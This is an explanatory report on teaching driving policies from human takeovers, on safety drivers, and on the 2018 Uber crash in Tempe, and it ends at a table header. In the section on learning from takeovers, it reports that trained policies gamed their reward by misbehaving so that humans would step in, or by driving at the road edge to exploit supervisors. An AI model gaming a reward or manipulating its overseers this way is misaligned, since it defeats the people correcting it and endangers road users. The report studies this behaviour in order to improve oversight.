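Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much worse than the expert a copying policy can be. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert meets, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. Its total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

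T²ε

One T counts the chances to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps for which the policy may stay lost afterwards. Their alternative, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), trains the policy on situations it has reached by itself. The extra cost then grows only as

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert drives from then on.

Take T = 100 and ε = 0.001, which at ten decisions a second is a ten-second drive:

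- copying: 100² × 0.001 = 10
- DAgger, with u = 1: 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1

After 1,000 steps, less than two minutes, the bound for copying equals the highest cost possible and so guarantees nothing.

A hundredfold improvement is the favourable case. The figure of 0.1 leaves out a constant that does not grow with T, and it depends on mistakes being easy to undo. If a wrong turn of the wheel puts the car in front of a lorry, no expert can recover, so u may be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 10. Also, ε for copying is the error rate in the expert's own situations, while ε for DAgger covers the messier situations that successive policies got into, where a policy may well make more mistakes.

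### Who decides when the human acts

DAgger works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, sometimes sharing control with the expert, and the computer records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Engineers add the labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

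At the end they keep whichever policy did best on validation. Nobody has to decide when to intervene, since the expert labels everything.

A person correcting a driving policy from inside a moving car gets no feedback if the steering wheel is disconnected. If their control comes and goes at random, they feel a lag and start to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the human decide when to take control. The policy drives until the supervisor judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The supervisor then takes over completely, steers back to safety and returns control, and the policy learns only from these recoveries.

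Kelly and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars with a safety driver on board. In the simulations, the policy left the road and collided less often than policies trained by DAgger or by copying human driving. At each takeover, the computer also recorded the policy's "doubt", measured by how much several copies of it disagreed. A vehicle could later switch to a more cautious controller when its doubt exceeded the average from the last quarter of takeovers. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react.

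Correcting a policy this way also requires someone to watch constantly. With *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the software instead alerts a supervisor when a situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. The supervisor sets a budget for how often to help, such as 1% of all steps, and the software derives its alert thresholds from the situations the policy has already visited. In a study where ten people each looked after three simulated robots while doing another task, the robots' performance was 80% higher than with the next best method. None of the experiments involved driving. A budget is a strange way to ration help on a road because, at 1%, the software alerts the supervisor in roughly the worst 1% of situations, even if the next 4% are dangerous too.

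### Learning from the takeover itself

When a supervisor takes over, the policy can learn both from the manoeuvre that follows and from the fact that the supervisor rejected what it was about to do. Several methods use this rejection in reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to choose the actions with the highest estimated long-term value.

Rewarding the policy whenever the human is driving fails badly. In early trials, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, found that the policy learned to misbehave constantly so that the human would always take over and earn it the reward. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had encountered a similar problem, in which a policy could exploit its human supervisors by driving at the edge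 of the road until they stepped in.

HACO, a method by Li, Peng and Zhou, trains the policy to assign a higher value to the human's action than to its own, and also penalizes it for causing a takeover. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two actions, treated as vectors of steering and acceleration. It is 0 when the actions point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions, such as when the policy steers left and the human steers right. The angle does not depend on the strength of the actions, so the penalty is also 0 if the policy brakes gently when the human makes an emergency stop. The policy can learn the difference between those two actions only from the values assigned to them.

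Peng and colleagues' own method, proxy value propagation, first appeared in 2023, and later work still builds on it. A neural network Q estimates the value of taking action a in situation s. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

J = average over takeovers of [ (Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_policy) + 1)² ]
  + average over all steps of [ (Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, a′))² ]

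Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The policy then chooses the action with the highest Q.

The first line pulls the value of the human's action towards +1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1. Suppose the policy chooses to squeeze past a cyclist and the supervisor brakes instead. If the network currently gives braking a value of 0.2 and squeezing past a value of 0.4, the first line contributes (0.2 − 1)² + (0.4 + 1)² = 0.64 + 1.96 = 2.6. Training reduces this by raising the value of braking and lowering the value of squeezing past. The second line spreads these values to earlier moments when nobody intervened. With γ = 0.99, a step leading directly to a situation worth 1 is worth 0.99, and a step ten steps earlier is worth about 0.90.

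Wherever the supervisor stepped in, the supervisor's action has a value close to 1, so the steps leading there also receive high values. The rule therefore teaches the policy how to recover from difficult situations but gives it little reason to avoid them.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy on when a supervisor intervenes, instead of having it copy what the supervisor does. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, when it should have learned to slow down earlier. RLIF scores the step just before an intervention −1 and every other step 0, so the policy learns to avoid whatever leads to interventions. The supervisor doesn't have to drive well, but must be more likely to intervene when the policy is doing badly. Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots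 and a real robot arm, but not on driving. On average, it did two to three times better than the best versions of DAgger. On a road, a car that never moved would collect no penalties unless the supervisor also intervened when it waited needlessly.

A supervisor who can see what the policy is about to do can intervene sooner. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a method that draws the vehicle's predicted path on the supervisor's screen. When the supervisor intervenes, the method trains the policy on the assumption that the same correction would also be preferable in the next few predicted situations. If it includes too few situations, the policy learns little about the danger ahead, but if it includes too many, the policy can learn to swerve two seconds after the swerve was right.

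### Results from 2025 and 2026

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a real vehicle from scratch on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. They extended proxy value propagation so that the network estimates a range of possible values for each action. At first the vehicle moved almost at random and the human often took over. Takeovers declined, rose at about 50,000 steps when traffic became more complex, and then fell again. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its route unaided, and it later drove a second route it had not trained on.

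Li, Wang and colleagues report about two hours of training, although 100,000 steps at ten steps per second take nearly 2.8 hours. They do not report the number of supervisors, takeovers or near misses. Even if nobody took over during the last 20,000 steps, those steps cover only 33 minutes of driving, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with needing a takeover every 11 minutes on average.

Their more detailed results come from the MetaDrive simulator, which generates road layouts and traffic. Training used 20 scenes, and testing used ten others.

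| Training method | Steps driven by a human | Collisions in training | Test drives completed | Collisions per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a human (SAC) | 0 of 1,000,000 | about 7,940 | 73% | 1.00 |
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 of 50,000 | 56 | 30% | 2.10 |
| Proxy value propagation | 15,700 of 50,000 | 34 | 80% | 0.65 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues' method | 14,800 of 50,000 | 32 | 83% | 0.31 |
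| Human driving throughout | 50,000 | 23 | 97% | 0.39 |

Having a human ready to take over reduced collisions during training from thousands to a few dozen, which is a strong case for supervision whenever a policy learns by trial and error. The finished policies were much less impressive, as the best one still failed to complete about one drive in six. Human driving in the simulator also led to a collision in roughly two drives out of five, which falls well short of the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

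*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures. Its system penalises takeovers and trains the policy most on moments when a human stepped in or a crash was close. In MetaDrive, the system had about 29 safety violations during training. The finished policy completed 85% of its test drives and averaged 0.75 violations per drive.

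*Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used corrections made with a keyboard to improve three existing driving models in CARLA, another driving simulator. The best model, LMDrive, raised its driving score on long routes from 27.0 to 35.6 out of 100. This score combines distance covered with traffic violations. On long routes, all three models covered more of the route but did worse on violations; LMDrive's violation score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.72 to 0.65. The paper's summary reports fewer violations, which is true of the shorter routes but not the long ones. Distance and violations should be judged separately, because a regulator would not accept more violations in exchange for more distance.

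Training on a small number of corrections can make a driving policy worse. After training with only 1,500 frames of human driving, LMDrive completed 35% of the long routes on average, compared with 47% before any correction. Shi and colleagues suspect that with so little data the model predicted incorrectly when a human would have taken over.

### Choosing between planned paths

People can also teach a policy by comparing paths, without touching the wheel. This suits the weights from the previous section, because each comparison is evidence about how much someone cares about delay, legality or a cyclist's comfort. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a standard formula to update a passenger's weights from comparisons between trips:

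chance of preferring A to B = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

The score is the negative weighted sum of a trip's costs. So far the passengers are simulated, and the method assumes that people prefer whichever trip left them in a better mood.

One comparison can reveal little about a person's weights. Under weight set A, waiting behind the cyclist had a cost of 0.34 and passing had a cost of 0.33, so the formula gives a 50.25% chance that someone with those weights prefers passing. Under set B, the costs were 0.27 and 0.365, and the chance is 47.6%. If people really were this inconsistent, a team would need about 4,000 comparisons of this pair to tell the two sets apart with 95% reliability, even though only one set makes the vehicle break the law. The team should therefore choose pairs of paths that differ sharply on the value in question.

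Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, learned preferences from vehicles already in customers' hands. They collected 11,162 takeovers from supervised production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers often take over too late, and sometimes when the car's plan was fine, so Ren and colleagues did not simply copy them. Their procedure was to

1. generate alternative paths for each moment, by starting the driver's correction up to several half-seconds earlier and by varying the plans the model had produced;
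2. train a second network to score paths, counting the path actually driven in the six seconds before a takeover as undesirable;
3. replace that path in the training data only if an alternative scored clearly higher;
4. retrain the planning part of the model on the revised data.

They tested the models in computer reconstructions of real scenes. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of them, a model that copied the drivers in 75.3%, and the model trained on the revised data in 81.6%. The gain over copying suggests that the drivers' late reactions had limited the policy's performance. But the last model still failed in almost one scene in five, and the training method still counts a needless takeover against the path it interrupted.

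"Human preference" in this field sometimes involves few people. The preferences in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) come from rule-based scores, so they reflect the values of whoever wrote the rules. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests ways of grading driving against 862 pairs of paths that GPT-4 labelled and people checked. Its researchers removed pairs with no clear preference, which might well have included the cyclist at the solid line. Someone assessing a vehicle should ask who made the comparisons and what happened to the cases on which people disagreed.

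### What supervisors teach without meaning to

Peng and colleagues derived a limit on how often a vehicle does something its supervisor would not want during training. In simplified notation, the expected number of unwanted actions, with later ones counting for less, is at most

(m + h × p) / (1 − γ)

where m is the rate at which the supervisor misses an unwanted action, h is the supervisor's own error rate, and p is the share of time the supervisor drives. With m = 0.001, h = 0.01, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.2. If a tired supervisor misses ten times as many unwanted actions, it rises to 1.1. If the supervisor instead makes ten times as many driving errors, it also rises to 1.1, but that part shrinks as the human drives less. Missed interventions remain at full weight, and people tend to watch less closely as a machine improves.

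Peng and colleagues limited sessions to an hour, with at least three hours' rest between them. They also made the policy's behaviour less random, because people found jittery driving exhausting to monitor. In CARLA, the steadier policy succeeded in 73% of tests, compared with 20% for the more random one. A team that wants good corrections therefore has to look after the people making them, partly by giving them a policy whose movements they can anticipate.

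Even a rested supervisor is inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act on what they remember as well as what they see, so the same person may respond differently to the same situation. For example, a driver who has just had a fright will brake earlier for the next cyclist. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, treats all human interventions as mixed in quality for a similar reason. This seems the right default for cars too.

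A late intervention can teach the policy the opposite of what the supervisor intended. Li, Peng and Zhou noticed a delay between a policy's mistake and the human's response. By the time the supervisor takes the wheel, the policy may already be correcting itself, and the computer then records that correction as the mistake. This is why HACO's penalty for an intervention depends on how far the policy's action differs from the human's.

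A takeover alone also doesn't show why the driver intervened. In Ren and colleagues' raw logs, 35.8% of takeovers concerned navigation, such as missing a right turn. Lane changes accounted for 33.5% and avoiding obstacles for 22.3%. A policy that treats every takeover as a warning of danger will learn the wrong thing when the driver only wanted a different road. Asking supervisors for their reason, by voice or from a short list after the drive, would help a lot.

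A policy can learn values specific to the few people who train it. The five people who trained Peng and colleagues' policies were all students in their twenties who played video games. Their instructions encouraged them to intervene whenever the vehicle did something they would not have done themselves, and so to teach it their personal style. The equipment also affected the results. People using a game controller tended to push the stick to its limits, and the policies HACO trained with the controller completed none of their test drives, compared with 36% for those trained with a steering wheel.

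A supervisor's driving experience may matter less than expected. Shi and colleagues found that corrections from experienced drivers improved the driving score by only 2 to 3% over those from inexperienced ones, but they attribute this to easy tasks in which almost anyone could see the error. When the car is behind a cyclist, the difficulty is deciding what people want it to do. If a supervisor loses patience after five seconds and crosses the solid line, the policy learns to break the law, and one employee has made a decision that belongs to the legislature. Corrections should therefore adjust the policy only within the hard rules, and a team should have several supervisors respond to the same recorded scenes before training. Where they disagree, someone with the authority to decide should settle the question in writing.

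Some dangers never prompt a correction. If a hazard arises once in 1,000 hours of driving, the chance of meeting it during a 2.8-hour training run is about 0.3%. Methods that learn from takeovers generally treat the absence of a takeover as approval, so anything the policy learns about such a hazard comes from ordinary driving without it. Fleets encounter far more hazards, but their drivers can correct only what they notice. Engineers have to stage rare dangers in simulation and ask supervisors to respond to them there.

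### When software chooses the moment

Constant supervision is expensive and tiring, so researchers are automating the decision to intervene. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained software to choose between letting a robot arm's policy continue and calling on one of two automatic helpers. A human supervisor in the usual role intervened 54% of the time. With the new software, human intervention fell to 0.8%, and the arm completed 90% of its tasks instead of 84%. A person could still override everything. The software also withheld help at intervals to find out what the policy could do alone, which would be much harder to justify in a car near a cyclist than with a robot arm at a workbench.

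During data collection, Shi and colleagues used a formula with hand-set weights to decide when the car was too close to something or too far off its path, and a human should take over. Afterwards, a network estimates the probability that a human would take over, and the vehicle blends its own action with an imitation of the human's, weighting the imitation by that probability. In one of their examples, the model steered −0.16 and the human −0.34, so a probability of 0.5 gives a harmless blend of −0.25. But if the model steered left around an obstacle and the human steered right, an equal blend would steer the car straight at it.

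Training software to imitate a supervisor's corrections does not put it under human control. If a city raises the minimum gap for passing cyclists from 1.5 metres to two, a supervisor who hears of the change will intervene the next morning when a car leaves only 1.6 metres. Software trained on last year's takeovers will not, so the part of the system that people relied on to correct the rest fails the tracking condition.

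People keep some control if they set the budget for requests, the price of calling for help and the thresholds, and if a named person understands what those numbers do. This can satisfy the tracing condition. An override adds less than it appears to, since the point of automating the decision is that nobody has to watch. The missing piece is a check on the moments when the software did not ask. A team can provide one by

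- drawing random stretches of driving in which the software requested no help;
- having supervisors who did not train it mark where they would have stepped in;
- repeating this after every change to the traffic rules, the policy or the thresholds.

The sample of reviewed driving has to be large. If reviewers find no missed dangers in three hours of driving, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the software misses fewer than about one an hour.

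## Supervising test vehicles on public roads

On a public road, the person who corrects a driving policy also has to protect everyone nearby from the mistakes that developers expect the software to make. Developers call this person a safety driver or test driver. "Onboard monitor" is a looser term for an employee who rides along, sometimes without a steering wheel within reach.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the department's 2026 rules, says a test driver must monitor the road, the vehicle's steering and braking, and how the automated driving system responds to its surroundings. The driver must also be ready to take over immediately. Even if a company intends the vehicle to operate without a driver, the test driver must watch the road as constantly as the driver of a Level 2 car.

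### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's data. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90 with one operator aboard, had been driving itself with Uber's automated driving system for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB thought methamphetamine might have impaired her judgement.

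| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between the last two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Would stay still |
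| 2.5 | Bicycle | Would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was still about 350 feet away. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous locations, so it never identified that she was walking steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

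Uber had limited the system's braking to avoid violent stops for hazards that were not there. If preventing a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, the system waited one second. During that second it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it gave the operator no alert. It then braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

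Even without the one-second wait, the car would have slowed little before impact. By a rough calculation, braking at Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to somewhere between 31 and 35 mph. Uber later raised its limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to the low 20s.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its factory system active, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

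The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and prosecutors later charged her over the death. She was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again six seconds before the crash, looked up with about one second left and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

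The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. Several company decisions had left an inattentive operator as the only protection:

- Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers but tested software that could not anticipate them.
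- It switched off the Volvo's emergency braking without matching what that system could do.
- In autumn 2017 it went from two people per vehicle to one, which allowed it to run more vehicles.
- It recorded video of its operators but rarely looked at it.
- It had no safety department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in the field.

No one responsible for safety had to consider what would happen if the software and the operator failed at the same time. This was a failure of tracing, even though Uber had set out the operator's duties clearly.

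### Running a test crew

Uber suspended road testing the next day and resumed it in December 2018 with very different arrangements.

| | Before the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the vehicle | One | Two |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 at most | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Check on attention | Occasional review of recorded video | A camera that sounds a chime after several seconds' inattention and notifies a supervisor |
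| Phone ban | Part of a general booklet | A separate policy that each operator acknowledges |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | A department separate from development |

Uber also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, ended the one-second wait and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it. In the company's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

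**Selection.** California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft of the state's rules, required test drivers to have held a licence for three years with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash causing injury or death. They also needed ten years without a conviction for driving under the influence. The Tempe operator had two speeding violations in the two years before Uber hired her, so she might well not have qualified. But these requirements screen out bad drivers, and her job was mostly to watch. Uber gave her an award for her performance in late 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

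Uber's test driver had completed a three-week training course and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The course included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, so more of the same training would probably not have helped. The California draft usefully requires training to match the driver's experience and the maturity of the software. A driver who learned on a version that failed every few minutes needs different training for one that fails once a month.

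**Crew size.** Uber's second operator had sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. When a new tablet made this simpler, Uber gave the task to the driver and stopped using a second operator. That person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver to stay off the phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

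Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's video reviews caught 18 test-vehicle operators breaking its phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It usually reviewed video only after someone had reported a problem, so the true number may have been much higher. Random checks would have taken little effort. Ten still frames chosen at random from the Tempe operator's last trip would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one in which she was looking down, and one such frame would have justified watching the rest of the video.

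**Authority to stop.** A safety driver can always take the wheel, but stopping a test programme is harder because it delays the company's work. After the crash, Uber let any employee report a concern and request a suspension, but someone else still had to approve it. It would be better to let safety drivers end their own runs without permission, and to have someone outside the development team decide when testing resumes.

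**The record of each intervention.** After a takeover, Uber's tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd behaviour by the software. The operator gave the details later. A record that others can learn from should include

- the time, place and software version;
- what the vehicle was about to do, and whether it had asked for help;
- the driver's reason for acting;
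- what a simulation predicts would have happened without the intervention;
- who reviewed the event and what they changed.

### What disengagement counts can show

A disengagement is any switch from automated to manual driving. For years California required companies to report their disengagements, and journalists and investors often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. The 2026 rules drop this requirement. The California DMV decided that the counts did not provide meaningful safety insights, because they mixed real failures with precautionary and routine takeovers.

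The Tempe trip shows that a count of interventions can mislead. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. She then switched it back on and did not intervene again until 0.02 seconds before impact. Until then, the record looked like 19 minutes of faultless driving. A low count may mean that the software is good, that the roads are easy or that nobody is watching. The count also becomes less reliable if managers reward a low one, because drivers then have a reason to delay taking over.

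Interventions can also cause crashes. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

Takeover counts are more useful for comparisons within one company than between companies. If the same crews drive the same routes under the same instructions, a sudden rise after a software update deserves investigation, as does a cluster of takeovers at one junction.

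California's replacement measure counts only takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This excludes many uninformative takeovers, but it may also exclude some of the most useful ones. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the Tempe trip, because it was working as designed. If an alert driver had braked for Herzberg, a company could have argued that there was no malfunction to report. California now also collects data on hard braking, stranded vehicles and miles travelled, which may capture some of these cases.

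Disengagement reports also provide evidence on how quickly test drivers respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes a 2019 analysis by Francesca Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. The mean takeover time ranged from 0.83 seconds at one manufacturer to 3.10 seconds at another. At 45 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in the shorter time and 62 metres in the longer.

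Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. A simple average of the four manufacturers could not be lower than about 1.4 seconds, so manufacturers with more takeovers must count for more in theirs. The slowest manufacturer accounts for at most about 14% of the cases, so the overall mean mostly describes the faster companies' crews.

These figures are a poor guide to how customers would respond. Test drivers know that the software is unfinished, have practised taking over and may, like Uber's operators, have instructions to keep their hands just above the wheel. A customer in a Level 3 car may be watching a film, and the average response time in the experimental studies covered by another review was 2.72 seconds. The data also leave out anyone who never took over. The Tempe operator responded to an alert in three seconds, but she failed to notice a pedestrian for almost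 five seconds when there was no alert.

### Fifty thousand miles

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's current sequence on 28 April 2026. A company with light vehicles must

1. test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver;
2. test them for another 50,000 miles without one;
3. apply for permission to deploy them commercially.

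Heavy vehicles must drive 500,000 miles in each phase. The company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. The draft rules required the company to run controlled tests simulating the vehicle's intended operating conditions before using public roads. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements set by the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

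Fifty thousand miles is enough to reveal common problems. A fault that occurs on average once every 10,000 miles has a 99% chance of appearing in that distance, but one that occurs once every million miles has only a 5% chance. If the vehicles complete a phase without a serious crash, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that they have fewer than one serious crash every 16,700 miles or so, which is not much more than many Americans drive in a year. In the first phase, even that limit applies to the vehicle and its safety driver together. Waymo needed more than 50 million miles to demonstrate its reduction in serious-injury crashes.

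Uber's crash in Tempe is a more direct warning that test mileage helps only if somebody looks for problems and has the authority to fix them. Uber's fleet had made about 50,000 trips on the 11.2-mile loop where the crash happened. If most of those trips covered the whole loop, the fleet had driven roughly half a million miles there, about ten times California's requirement, and the software still could not anticipate a person crossing between junctions.

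The mileage requirement is therefore best understood as a minimum amount of practice, and most of the evidence that a vehicle is safe has to come from the safety case. The DMV decided that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the case, because the full evidence can be technical and very long, but this makes the case harder to judge. The draft allowed the department to consult outside experts, who should ask to see the evidence behind the most important claims.

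### Taking the person out

Before removing the safety driver, a developer has to find something else to do each part of the driver's job.

| What the safety driver did | What replaces it | How to test the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed what the software misunderstood | Better perception and a separate emergency braking system | Stage encounters with people who break the rules |
| Took over when something broke | The vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition by itself | Disable sensors, brakes and computers one at a time |
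| Obeyed police and firefighters | Remote staff and manual override controls | Run drills with the local emergency services |
| Reported odd behaviour | Automatic logs and regular review | Check whether the logs catch what drivers reported |

The developer should also replay every recent intervention in simulation with the current software and no driver. If any replay ends in a collision, the safety driver should stay until engineers have fixed the cause and tested the fix. The staged tests are still necessary for hazards that the drivers missed. A named person who understands the results should then approve removing the safety driver for particular roads, speeds and weather, and write down in advance what would require the driver to return.

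Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, show why someone outside the company should check whether the onboard monitors have gone. Elon Musk announced their removal seven months before signs appeared, in August 2026, that the whole local fleet was running without them, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the creator of a website that tracks the vehicles. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) also presents this only as a possibility.

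Tesla then expanded quickly. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that, by Tesla's own figures, the fleet had driven 380,000 miles without onboard monitors by late July and more than a million by 3 September. The September total is 20 times the distance California requires for a phase. But it is little evidence of safety without a count of crashes over the same miles, and the fleet drove most of those miles in about six weeks of summer.

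Also on 3 September, Tesla opened a service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. US regulators opened an audit within hours, as Ian from GCEV (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab drops wheel, pedals and mirrors as US regulator opens an audit*. After the Tempe crash, Uber could put a second person back in its cars and reduce their speed. If a software update makes a Cybercab unsafe, Tesla can put an employee on board, but that employee will have no steering wheel or brake pedal.

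## Keeping a supervising driver attentive

A customer driving a Level 2 car has the same job as a test driver, but no training course, no limit on hours and no supervisor who checks the video. The finished product also seldom needs correcting, which makes it harder for the customer to stay attentive.

### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

People waiting for a rare event become worse at noticing it the longer they wait, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating alerts in automated cars, describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than people driving manually, even with an audible warning. Later studies by Merat and colleagues found that drivers looked less at the centre of the road and grew more tired as the level of automation rose.

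Young and Stanton argued in 2002 that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of them, so a driver with almost nothing to do has less attention available when something happens.

Drivers trust a system more with every uneventful mile, and this is partly reasonable. A commuter who drives 40 miles each working day, with a system that needs the driver to intervene once every 5,000 miles, will go about six months between interventions. Over those months the driver gets good evidence that the system copes with ordinary days, and relaxes because of it, but the next intervention will be needed on an unusual day. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff et al., 2025) quotes a Tesla owner who no longer paid full attention on familiar roads because "I've gotten comfortable with it over time".

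Drivers' skills also fade when they rely on automation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that when a machine takes over routine work, its operator loses the practice and involvement needed in an emergency. Another owner told the Delft researchers that turning the automation off felt "like starting out driving again".

As a result, some drivers look away, while others look straight at a stopped lorry and wait for the car to brake because it has always braked before. One of the Tesla owners described his state of mind on Autopilot as "enjoying the ride versus driving". A reminder to look up doesn't help a driver who is already watching the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which contains the international rules for Level 2 systems, acknowledges that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess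 whether the driver's mind is on the task.

### A month with a Volvo, a month with a Tesla

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research organisation, worked with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on two studies of how drivers' behaviour changes over their first month with Level 2 automation. Volunteers used a car fitted with cameras as if it were their own. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises both studies.

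In the first study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system controls speed and steering but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) compared how often drivers ate, groomed themselves or handled a phone with the system on and with it off. They analysed three groups of drivers separately because Volvo updated the software during the three years of data collection.

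| Group | Drivers | Software | Distraction with Pilot Assist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Original | Higher in the second fortnight than the first |
| B | 10 | Better lane centring | Higher in the second fortnight than the first |
| C | 9 | Better lane centring and new attention reminders | High from the start, at more than 30% of the time |

All three groups were more distracted with the system on than when driving unaided. The researchers could not attribute the differences between groups to the software, because they had also changed their recruitment and chosen only people who drove a lot on highways. The results therefore don't show that the new reminders in group C failed or backfired. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, so easier stretches of road may explain some of the extra distraction. Each group had only nine or ten people, so one or two unusual drivers could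 have greatly affected its results.

The second study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Each driver first received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. About 98% of these went no further than the first stage, a silent message on the screen with a flashing blue light.

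| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
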